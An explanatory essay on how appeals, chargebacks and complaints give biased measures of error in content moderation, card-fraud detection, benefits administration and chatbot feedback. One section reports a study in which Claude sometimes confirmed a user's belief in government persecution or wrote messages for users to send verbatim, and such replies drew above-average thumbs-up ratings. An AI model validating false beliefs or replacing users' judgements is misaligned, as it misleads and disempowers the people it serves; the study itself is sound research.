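The rate also depends on who brings the disputes. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on digital safety and the media brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 examined disputes about content left up, and they won 68% of them. Such groups gather cases partly to document a pattern, so they have reason to choose clear ones. Hate speech accounted for two-thirds of the examined disputes about content left up. When those cases are excluded, the rate at which the centre disagreed with platforms falls from 63% to just under half.

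Separating the two routes within a single policy is more informative than any overall rate.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Adult nudity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
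| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

In disputes about restricted goods, all the errors the centre found were wrongful removals. This could mean that platforms' filters for drugs and weapons are too strict, but there were only 19 cases, and the people who brought them may have misunderstood the rules. The hate-speech figures don't show that platforms are too lenient overall either, because the centre found errors in both directions and nobody knows how many errors of each kind went uncontested.

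Platforms often keep their original decision even after losing a dispute. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms carried out its decisions on the three organisations' disputes. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies ruled against YouTube in all 12 disputes they decided on their merits, and Google implemented none of the rulings. A platform that counts only its own reversals as errors will omit such cases.

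### Accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned

The Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, point out in their theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform could define it as the share of decisions that were not overturned. This share is easy to calculate because the platform already has the records, but the platform can raise it by granting fewer appeals.

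A hypothetical platform's software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. Authors appeal 50,000 removals, including 30,000 of the wrongful ones, and at first the reviewers grant exactly those 30,000 appeals. Managers then tell the reviewers to be stricter.

| | Original appeal policy | Stricter appeal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
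| Appeals granted | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy as share not overturned | 97% | 99% |
| True share of correct removals | 90% | 90% |

The score rises by two points although the software is the same and 20,000 more people have lost appeals they should have won. Hiding the appeal button would have a similar effect. A platform can also appear to miss fewer violations by rejecting more user reports, because it then confirms fewer misses. Agarwal and colleagues don't accuse any platform of doing this, but they note that platforms' reports have used labels such as "automation overturn rate" for their accuracy figures.

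The platform could instead audit a random sample of its removals. With a sample of 2,000, the platform in the example would find about 200 errors and estimate its accuracy at 90%, give or take 1.3 percentage points, whatever its appeal policy. It could then use reversals to check the audit, because there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if the platform calculates accuracy from the reversals, it can no longer use them to check the result.

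Sampling has weaknesses too. The auditors usually work from the same rulebook and training as the people who decide appeals, so they may share a misreading of the policy. A sample of 2,000 posts from across the EU would also contain very few in Maltese or Estonian. And re-examining removals measures only precision. To estimate recall, staff must look for violations among the posts left up. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, they would have to read about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) shows that a platform can reduce this work by using a trained classifier to group posts by how likely they are to violate the rules, then sampling from each group.

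Davy notes that outside experts commissioned by Facebook similarly recommended in 2019 that the company publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

### What platforms reported for late 2025

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* standardised the reports for data from July 2025. Platforms must now give accuracy, precision and recall for automated removals and explain how they calculated these figures. Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025.

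| Platform, from lowest recall to highest | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, users' content | 0.0015 | 0.8635 | 0.9892 |
| Facebook | 0.52 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instagram | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| LinkedIn | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pinterest | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| TikTok | 0.938 | 0.976 | 0.918 |
| Snapchat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| X | 0.9865 | 0.998 | 0.9884 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9996 | 0.9627 | 0.977 |

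Facebook's row shows why Wei and colleagues prefer precision and recall to accuracy, the share of all items that the software classified correctly. Facebook reported 100% accuracy while missing 48% of violations. Both figures can be true after rounding if nearly all posts follow the rules, because leaving those posts up counts as a correct decision. Facebook's precision of 0.96 implies that 4% of its automated removals were wrong. If the same share applied to all 171.8 million actions that Facebook reported taking proactively for breaches of its terms, about 7 million would have been mistakes.

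YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. If the three figures in that row describe one set of items, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules. Out of a million items, the software would have caught about 16 violations, missed about 10,800 and wrongly removed two or three other items. Software that removed nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate.

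YouTube's moderation is probably not as bad as its reported recall of 0.0015 for users' content suggests. In its report for the previous half-year, Google says that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content. It also estimates, from a random sample of views, that 0.14% to 0.15% of views in the second quarter of 2025 were of violating videos, not counting spam. The recall may be so low because it counts only videos that software removed without human involvement, so that a video flagged by software and removed by a person counts as a miss. Trujillo and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they say the gap between this recall and the 0.9996 reported for advertisements raises questions about what the figures mean.

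TikTok's recall figure seems to be the share of enforcement that software handled alone, rather than the share of all violations that software caught. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports the company's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision in the table. This reading assumes that "violating content" means only content that TikTok eventually found. If 1,000 videos break the rules and software removes 600, people remove 40 and nobody finds the other 360, then software did 94% of the enforcement but its recall is only 60%.

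The arithmetic supports this reading. For a given precision and recall, accuracy is lowest when the test set contains no innocent items that the software correctly left alone:

lowest possible accuracy = 1 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)

For TikTok this gives 0.917, and the company reported 0.918. If its three figures come from one set of items, about 96% of that set must have broken the rules, compared with about 1% for YouTube, so TikTok can't have tested its software on an ordinary sample of posts. Snapchat's precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 0.896, but it reported 0.84, so its three figures can't all describe the same items.

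Ranking platforms by this table would mostly compare how they define their figures. The figures could become comparable if every platform reported precision from a random sample of removals and recall from a sample that included posts left up, and stated how it drew both samples.

### Content ID and the meaning of silence

According to Google's report, YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares each uploaded video with a database of audio and video files supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, it automatically makes a claim on the owner's behalf. Depending on the owner's settings, the claim can block the video, give the owner a share of its revenue or only provide viewing statistics.

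A low dispute rate does not show that the undisputed claims are correct, because uploaders who stay silent may not agree with them. The appeal-based definition of accuracy has much the same problem. An uploader loses nothing noticeable when a claim only collects statistics, and little when it takes revenue from a video that earns a few cents. Uploaders have a strong reason to object mainly when a claim blocks a video or takes a substantial income, so the dispute rate partly reflects which settings copyright owners choose.

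A match can also be correct and still lead to a wrongful claim. A critic who quotes ten seconds of a film in a review may have a legal right to do so. Matching software can identify the ten seconds, but whether the use was lawful depends on its purpose and the country's law. An audit of Content ID would need to draw claims at random, including undisputed ones, and have reviewers judge separately whether the match was right and whether the use was allowed.

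## Card disputes and chargebacks as fraud labels

Companies that detect card fraud label a payment as fraud if the cardholder reports it as fraud, and as legitimate if nobody disputes it within a set period. They use these labels to train and test the next model. Most of the labels are probably right, but the process predictably labels some fraud as legitimate and some legitimate payments as fraud. It also produces no reliable labels for payments that the model stopped.

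### What each payment leaves behind

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system much like the one the researchers' industrial partner used. When someone pays, the terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules block payments that look clearly fraudulent. The system authorises the rest, then scores them with further rules and a machine-learning model that compares each purchase with the cardholder's usual spending. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and label the payments genuine or fraudulent. In other systems, the model can stop a payment before it goes through.

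If a fraudulent payment goes through and no investigator checks it, the cardholder has to notice it and dispute it with their bank within the card network's time limit. If the bank accepts the dispute, it takes the money back through the network from the merchant's bank, which usually recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this chargeback.

| Payment | What it leaves behind | Label |
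|---|---|---|
| Declined, fraudulent | No charge to dispute | None, or assumed fraud |
| Declined, honest | No charge to dispute | None, or assumed fraud |
| Checked by an investigator | The cardholder's answer | Usually right, and quick |
| Approved, fraudulent, disputed | A chargeback | Fraud, often weeks later |
| Approved, fraudulent, unnoticed | Nothing | Honest (wrong) |
| Approved, honest, undisputed | Nothing | Honest |
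| Approved, honest, disputed as fraud | A chargeback | Fraud (wrong) |

Small frauds are probably the likeliest to end up with the label "honest", because few people investigate a strange charge of $3.

A chargeback is a fraud label only if the cardholder's complaint was about fraud. According to CFPB's *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), 40% of disputes on general-purpose credit cards in 2024 concerned cancelled recurring payments, such as subscriptions. Another 21% concerned services the customer never received, and only 10% were in the category that includes charges the cardholder didn't recognise. A company that used every chargeback as a fraud label would train its model to treat payments for unwanted subscriptions as fraud.

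### Measured and true accuracy

Suppose a model scores 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It flags 900, and 600 of those are fraudulent, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 60%. Cardholders dispute three-quarters of the frauds that go through. Another 100 customers dispute legitimate purchases that the model didn't flag, claiming they were fraud.

If the company declines the 900 flagged payments, it receives 400 chargebacks from the payments it approved, 300 for real frauds and 100 for honest purchases. Declined payments can't produce chargebacks, so the company can't use chargebacks to check whether its declines were right, and it might count all 900 as fraud it caught. If it lets every payment through to test the model, it receives 450 more chargebacks, all from the flagged payments.

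| | Truth | Declines counted as fraud | Every payment let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments that count as fraud | 600 | 900 | 450 |
| Other payments that count as fraud | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 69% | 53% |

Counting declines as fraud makes the model look better than it is, and relying on disputes alone makes it look worse. Both methods give the correct number of missed frauds, but only because the 100 false disputes, wrongly labeled as fraud, happen to offset the 100 unnoticed frauds, wrongly labeled as legitimate.

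*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case where its method's precision was understated. Many accounts the method flagged looked like false alarms because they were missing from the platform's list of known fraudsters, but the platform later banned them in other fraud cases.

### Late labels

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud chargebacks took to reach the payments company Ant International. For payments made in April and May 2026, 64% of the chargebacks had arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. If the company had finalised its labels after 30 days, it would have recorded more than a third of the payments later charged back as fraud as honest. The percentages exclude any chargebacks that arrived after late October and all frauds that nobody reported.

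Fraudsters can also change their methods before the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that they adapt to avoid detection while keeping their payments statistically similar to honest ones, and that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

### Combining investigators' answers with disputes

Investigators' answers arrive much sooner than disputes, but they cover few payments, and the model itself chooses which ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained two models. One learned only from investigators' recent answers and the other from older payments whose labels had come from disputes or the lack of them. The combined fraud score is a simple average:

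fraud score = ½ × score from the investigators' model + ½ × score from the delayed-label model

Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers retrained both every day and assumed that investigators could check the 100 cards with the highest combined scores. They tested the method on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The table gives results for the larger of their two datasets, from 2014 and 2015. The last column shows the probability that the model gives a random fraudulent payment a higher score than a random legitimate one.

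| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Chance of ranking a fraud higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, in separate models | 37 | 94% |
| Investigators' answers only | 32 | 87% |
| Every payment from the past week | 30 | 96% |
| Both kinds, in one model | 25 | 91% |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 94% |

A single model trained on both kinds of label did no better than one that ignored the investigators' answers, presumably because the delayed labels vastly outnumbered those answers. The third row assumes that investigators label every payment immediately, which no company could achieve. The model in that row was best at ranking payments overall but worse at choosing the 100 cards to check. Investigators' answers concern suspicious payments, so they are especially useful for telling frauds from honest payments that look like fraud.

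A standard correction for biased samples made the results worse. It gives less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators are most likely to check, which are also the most likely to be fraudulent. With the correction, the model trained on investigators' answers found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 32.

The experiment assumed that all delayed labels arrive after 7 days, or 15 in a second version. That looks optimistic compared with Ant's figures, although the two companies' customers may report fraud at different speeds. Longer delays would probably make investigators' answers even more valuable. The test also treated the company's labels as correct, so a model that caught an unreported fraud would have scored lower for it.

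More recently, Han and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels needed. They first trained a model on 24.5 million payment histories without fraud labels. For each history, the model had to pick out the true continuation from several with similar amounts and numbers of payments, which pushed it to learn finer patterns, such as switching cards after a refusal. They then trained it further on labelled payments from Ant's digital wallet business. With only 76 labelled frauds, the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest contained 28% of the fraud. Without the first stage, the same kind of model reached 10%, even with 732 labelled frauds. This method helps when labels are scarce, but it doesn't correct wrong ones, and a few mistakes among 76 examples could matter a lot.

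### Customers who dispute their own purchases

First-party fraud, or "friendly fraud", usually means a customer disputes a payment they really made. The definitions often include honest mistakes. Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026), a report by the research firm Javelin, counts any legitimate payment that a customer disputes because they don't recognise it or want to avoid paying. Only the deliberate disputes are fraud, but the motive hardly matters for a fraud model, because both kinds of dispute falsely label the payment as fraud.

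Disputes caused by confusion seem to be common. The CFPB cites a survey in which up to 24% of people who had disputed a payment did so because they didn't recognise the description on their statement. The statement may name a payment processor or a parent company instead of the merchant. Javelin found that customers went straight to their bank in 75% of disputes. When they asked the merchant first, the merchant settled 44% of cases just by answering their question.

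Estimates of first-party fraud vary widely, partly because they are shares of different things. Visa reports that surveyed merchants put it at 18% of fraud disputes, and PYMNTS's *Visa* quotes Visa's North American head of risk giving an industry estimate of up to 16%. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) gives 21% of all chargebacks for one group it studied. In PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims made up 4.5% of the money involved in fraud, about double the share a year earlier. Chargebacks911, which sells chargeback services to merchants, attributes to Visa an estimate of up to 75% of all chargebacks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others unless it includes confusion and ordinary complaints about purchases.

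A range of roughly 16% to 21% is more plausible but still weak evidence. Merchants who answer a survey often have to guess which customers were lying, and they lose money on both honest and dishonest disputes. The share also depends on the fraud model. In the example above, false disputes made up 25% of chargebacks when the company declined the flagged payments and 12% when it let them through, although customers behaved the same way in both cases. A model that stops more card theft will therefore increase the share of first-party fraud among the chargebacks that remain.

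The outcome of a dispute doesn't show who was right. Javelin reports that consumers win about nine disputes in ten, but banks have a commercial reason to side with them, because customers who get a full refund tend to keep using the card. Visa also decides many fraud disputes by rule. According to a guide from ChargebackStop, an online merchant that skipped an extra identity check called 3-D Secure is automatically liable, and nobody reviews the evidence at that stage.

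Under a rule that Visa (2023) introduced, a merchant can defend a disputed payment by showing two earlier, undisputed purchases that used the same card details and, for example, the same device. This should catch many false claims. But it again takes the lack of a dispute as proof that the cardholder made the purchase, so a relative who had secretly used the card twice before would leave the same evidence as the cardholder.

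Americans filed 158 million card disputes in 2025, 29% more than in 2021, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026). Toohey objects to the term "friendly fraud" because a dispute is often the customer's only remedy. The increase could reflect more theft, more dishonest customers, worse service from merchants or easier dispute forms. Javelin found that 83% of banks attributed rising disputes to customers' greater awareness of the process.

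### Honest payments that the model stops

A false decline, in which the system refuses an honest payment, can cost the merchant a sale and leave the customer unable to pay. An honest customer may try again with another card, but so may a fraudster, so a successful second attempt doesn't prove the refusal was wrong. Han and colleagues describe an apparent fraudster who changed cards after one refusal, changed both card and device after the next, and got a payment through two minutes after the first attempt.

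Their results also give a rough idea of how many honest customers a fraud model affects. Ant intervenes in the riskiest 0.5% of payments. In tests on past payments to small merchants, that group contained 14.3% of the recorded fraud, and the model's average precision was 0.87%. Average precision is the mean of the model's precision at each fraud's place in the ranking. If precision falls as one moves down the ranking, as it normally does, then

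precision in the riskiest 0.5% ≤ average precision ÷ recall = 0.87% ÷ 14.3% ≈ 6%

At least 94% of the flagged payments therefore had no record of fraud. Even if cardholders had reported only half of the fraud, nearly nine in ten of the flagged payments would have been honest. The limits for Ant's other two businesses are about 3% and 6%. These figures suggest that a useful fraud model can inconvenience many honest customers for each thief it stops. They don't give a rate of false declines, because some interventions may be extra checks and Ant's existing controls may already have removed the most obvious fraud.

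To get the missing labels directly, Ant had three models score small merchants' payments for eight weeks in mid-2026 without stopping any, so that flagged frauds could produce chargebacks too. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest contained 30% of the fraud, compared with 7% for the older system. Both flagged the same number of payments, so the new model must also have flagged fewer honest ones, at least by these labels. When the models then began to intervene, the new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the older system's (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%).

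Letting fraud through is expensive, so a company might let through only a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses reject inference, which estimates how blocked payments would have turned out. It also recommends that platforms give buyers a way to challenge a block, which would produce some evidence about false declines.

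### When the chargeback rate becomes a target

Card networks penalise merchants whose customers dispute too many payments. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for online and other remote payments:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

In April 2026, Visa lowered the limit for merchants in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region from 2.2% to 1.5%. The limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each report or dispute once a merchant has repeatedly exceeded the limit. Merchants' banks face lower limits, starting at 0.5% across all their merchants, so they have reason to pressure merchants whose rates are well below 1.5%.

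The ratio isn't a fraud rate, because it also includes complaints about cancelled subscriptions and late parcels. It can apparently count a fraud twice if the bank reports it and the cardholder also disputes it. Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) notes that winning a dispute doesn't remove it from the ratio. Visa does exclude fraud reports that the merchant answers with qualifying evidence of earlier purchases.

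A merchant can get under the limit by declining more payments. Suppose it settles 200,000 payments a month and receives 3,200 reports and disputes, a ratio of 1.6%. At $8 each, it would owe $25,600 in fees. It then tightens its fraud model and declines another 10,000 payments, 400 of which would have led to a report or dispute. The ratio falls to 2,800 ÷ 190,000, or 1.47%, but the merchant has declined 9,600 payments that nobody would have contested.

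Merchants can also use refunds to keep their dispute counts down. Visa doesn't count disputes that merchants settle through its pre-dispute services, and Basis Theory, a payments technology company, describes how a merchant near the limit could refund every customer who seemed likely to dispute. Customers benefit by getting their money back sooner, but if the merchant takes its fraud labels only from chargebacks, a refunded fraud may enter the training data as a legitimate payment.

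A falling chargeback rate is therefore ambiguous, even when a merchant presents it as a success. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reports that Raise, a gift card exchange, reduced its rate from 0.53% to 0.29% with new fraud models. To know whether the models had become more accurate, Raise would also need to know how many honest orders they refused. The company also cut manual reviews from as many as 18% of orders to 0.25%. This saves a lot of work but probably leaves Raise with far fewer of the quick labels that helped most in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' experiment.

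## Errors in the affected person's favour

Card disputes are mostly about payments that a fraud model let through, but complaints about loans and benefits come mostly from people the model refused. People who wrongly get a loan, extra benefits or a low risk score have little reason to object and may not know about the error, so complaints can fall while the model gets worse.

### An update that halves complaints and nearly doubles errors

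Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 2,000 of them aren't entitled to it. The agency's model wrongly denies 300 people and wrongly approves 200. After an update, it wrongly denies 150 and wrongly approves 800. One in ten wrongly denied people complains, and nobody complains about a wrongful approval. The last column shows what would happen if the model approved everyone.

| | Before the update | After the update | Approving everyone |
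|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Wrongful approvals | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| All errors | 500 | 950 | 2,000 |
| Complaints | 30 | 15 | 0 |

The update halves complaints but increases errors by 90%. Mistaken complaints would also fall, because the new model denies fewer people. If 1% of correctly denied applicants complain, their complaints drop from 18 to 12. Even a random audit of denials would be reassuring, because the share of wrongful denials falls from 14% to 11%. The agency would have to check approvals to discover that the share of wrongful approvals had risen from 2.5% to 9.2%.

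A team that tunes its model to reduce complaints will tend to make it more lenient without intending to, because each time it lowers the threshold for approval, fewer people have a reason to object. If the team tests several versions and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it will usually choose the most lenient.

### Why officials give in

Public offices had this problem long before they used models. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyses an official who decides whether to grant a request on evidence that may be misleading. The applicant knows the right answer and complains only about a wrongful refusal. A superior investigates some cases and penalises the official for any mistake found.

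Suppose the evidence points to refusal and is right with probability *q*. If the official refuses, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and in that case the applicant complains. If the official approves anyway, the decision is wrong with probability *q*, but nobody complains. When both mistakes carry the same penalty, refusing is at least as safe as approving only if

(1 − q) × chance of investigation after a complaint ≤ q × chance of investigation without one

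If the evidence is right 90% of the time and the superior investigates every complaint, the superior must also check at least one in nine uncontested approvals. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, the figure is one in four. With fewer checks, an official who cares only about avoiding penalties will approve people who probably shouldn't qualify. The superior can prevent this by checking more uncontested approvals or by investigating fewer complaints. Prendergast shows that an organisation may do best to do both, even though this leaves some justified complaints uninvestigated.

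The Los Angeles police provide some evidence. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by members of an anti-gang squad, the department began investigating every complaint against an officer. Prendergast (2021) found in *Drive and Wave* that arrests per crime had fallen by 40% by 2002. Late that year, commanders gained the power to dismiss complaints they thought frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate was back at its 1998 level. The rate barely changed at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, even in areas surrounded by the city police's territory, so a general change in crime is an unlikely explanation.

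Fewer arrests don't necessarily mean more errors, since officers may have stopped making some arrests they should never have made. The use of force per crime rose by 35% after the department relaxed its oversight. But Prendergast attributes much of the fall in arrests to the reform giving suspects more power to hold officers to account while doing little for victims whose cases officers neglected.

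The drift reverses if only people harmed by leniency complain. When a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the victim can object and newspapers may report it. When a court detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody can point to the mistake. If a team tuned a bail model to the complaints it received, the model would recommend detaining more and more people. Card disputes also push fraud models toward strictness.

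### What auditors find in British benefits

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions measures errors in both directions by having a specialist team check a sample of benefit claims each year. These checks audit a whole benefit system, not a model. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the department measures five or six benefits a year and reuses earlier rates for most of the others. Sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26.

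The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that overpayments were 3.2% of spending that year (£9.9 billion) and underpayments 0.4% (£1.2 billion). "Official error" in the table means a mistake by the authorities to which no one outside them materially contributed.

| Benefit | Overpaid claims per 100 | Underpaid claims per 100 | Spending overpaid | Overpaid through official error | Spending underpaid |
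|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension Credit | 33 | 4 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Universal Credit | 21 | 2 | 8.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Housing Benefit | 15 | 3 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Personal Independence Payment | 3 | Under 1 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Disability Living Allowance | 2 | 7 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| State Pension | 2 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

About 24 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, were wrong, but only 2 in 100 were underpaid, and only those claimants had a reason to ask for a correction. Even if all of them had appealed and won, appeals would have missed roughly nine in ten of the incorrect awards.

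The totals make the department's own decisions look more skewed towards overpayment than they are. Most overpayments happened because claimants gave wrong or outdated information, and the department suspected fraud in many of these cases. The underpayment figure covers only official error, because the department now publishes underpayments caused by claimants' mistakes separately. For official error alone, overpayments and underpayments were each about 0.4% of spending. A model trained to copy the officials' decisions might therefore make errors of similar value in both directions, but claimants would still have a reason to report only the underpayments.

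Some people don't know that they are receiving too much, so urging them to be honest would not uncover the error. For example, Personal Independence Payment helps with the extra costs of disability, and a claimant whose condition improves may be entitled to less. The department leaves a case out of its main overpayment figure if it wouldn't reasonably expect the claimant to know to report the change. Overpayments in these cases came to 3.6% of spending on the benefit (£1.03 billion), compared with 2.3% in the main figure.

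Underpaid people can be unaware of the error too. More State Pension claims were underpaid than overpaid, partly because some National Insurance records omitted years that people had spent caring for others at home. The authorities had to search for those who might be affected and invite them to apply for a correction.

### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The federal government funds the benefits, and the states decide who gets them. States review about 50,000 sampled cases a year, and federal reviewers recheck roughly half of these, according to FOX 4's *USDA* (2026). A US Department of Agriculture press release (USDA (2026)) puts the payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The rate adds overpayments to underpayments, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel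 out. Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program's Broken Incentive Structure* reports that overpayments made up more than 87% of the total. The split was similar the year before, when the overpayment rate was 9.26% and the underpayment rate was 1.67%, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*.

In *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, leppekja points out that the underpayment rate leaves out eligible people whom a state refused altogether. States audit a separate sample of denials and terminations, so the two audits together cover errors in both directions. For the second audit, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives an error rate of 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that reviewers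 record an error if the notice sent to the household was unclear, even if the denial was correct, so the rate isn't the share of households wrongly refused.

States will soon have a financial reason to concentrate on the payment error rate. From fiscal year 2028, they must pay 5% of benefit costs if the rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if between 8% and 10%, and 15% if higher, according to Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data*. Wrongful denials don't count towards these charges.

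Suppose a state pays out $100 million in benefits, $9 million of it in error. Its error rate is 9%, so it owes its funder $10 million. It then refuses all applicants with irregular earnings, whose benefits are hard to calculate. This group had received $10 million, including $3 million paid in error. The state now pays out $90 million, $6 million of it in error, so its error rate falls to 6.7% and it owes $4.5 million. Most of the people it refused may have been entitled to help. This is the opposite of the drift that claimants' complaints produce, because the pressure comes from a funder that penalises wrong payments but not wrongful refusals. States can also lower the rate by improving their checks, so a fall alone is not evidence that they have become too strict.

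### Chatbot errors that users like

*Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) argues that feedback improves decisions when consumers want the same outcome as the organisation. This might make feedback more reliable for chatbots, whose users seldom gain from a wrong answer, but users can still like a bad answer without recognising that it is bad.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages for users to send word for word to a partner or relative.

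The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, after a smaller model filtered out those with little relevance. In a test against human graders, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human grade on a four-level scale. This is a loose standard, since a grade of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a grade of "severe". The model found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

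To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was below average when the text suggested that harm to a user's value judgements or actions had actually occurred, but it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

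The low ratings after harmful actions partly reflect the method, because the model treated expressions of regret as one sign of harm. Users who acted on bad advice and remained happy with it would often not have been counted as harmed. The difference between actions and beliefs still makes sense, because someone who sends a hurtful message may soon get an angry reply, while someone who becomes convinced of a conspiracy may never come across anything that changes their mind.

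The study can't establish that users gave high ratings because of the potentially disempowering replies. Each rating covers a whole conversation, people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But a developer who searched for errors only in conversations rated thumbs down would find fewer of these cases than in a random sample of rated conversations, and training on the ratings could make such replies more common.

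### When favourable errors matter less

Some people would defend the update in the benefits example because it spares 150 people a wrongful denial. It also adds 600 wrongful approvals, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful denial does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful approval. That could easily be true for a small emergency payment, since a family refused one may go without food, while the government loses a small sum for each wrongful approval. In Pension Credit, a third of claims were overpaid, but more than half of these overpayments were under £10 a week.

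This is a good argument for weighting errors by the harm they do, but a team can't apply the weights unless it knows how many errors of each kind there are. Complaints would suggest that wrongful denials had halved, but the team couldn't tell from them whether wrongful approvals had risen by 600 or by 1,800. At a weighting of four to one, a rise of 1,800 would mean the update did more harm than good.

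The argument is strongest when the sum is small and the organisation can absorb the loss. It is much weaker when the mistake harms somebody else. If a hostel has 50 beds, a person who wrongly gets one may keep out someone who needs it more. A dangerous driver who wrongly gets a licence puts other people at risk.

An error in someone's favour can also harm them later. The Department for Work and Pensions recovered about £1.2 billion of overpayments in 2025–26, and American states have to recoup SNAP overpayments when they identify them. A family that spent the money in good faith can then fall into debt. A borrower who gets a loan they can't afford may end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

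### Finding errors that nobody reports

Other people sometimes have a reason to report an error in someone's favour. Victims can object when police ignore a crime, and a company that loses a public contract can challenge false statements in the winner's bid. Prendergast recommends strengthening oversight of the police by both victims and suspects. But outsiders report only what they can see. Undeclared partners and undeclared savings are both among the main causes of Universal Credit fraud, and a neighbour is much more likely to notice a partner than savings. Rivals and neighbours may also make false accusations.

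An agency could encourage people to report their own overpayments by promising not to punish them. Somebody who thinks only about money will still stay silent unless

repayment < chance of detection × (repayment + penalty if caught)

If someone is overpaid £1,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty for staying silent would have to exceed £19,000, on top of repayment, to make reporting the cheaper choice on average. Waiving the penalty for people who come forward therefore does little unless the agency also catches many of those who don't. Letting them keep some of the money would help, as would making it easy to report, since many people would presumably do so out of honesty. None of these measures would prompt reports from people who don't know about the error.

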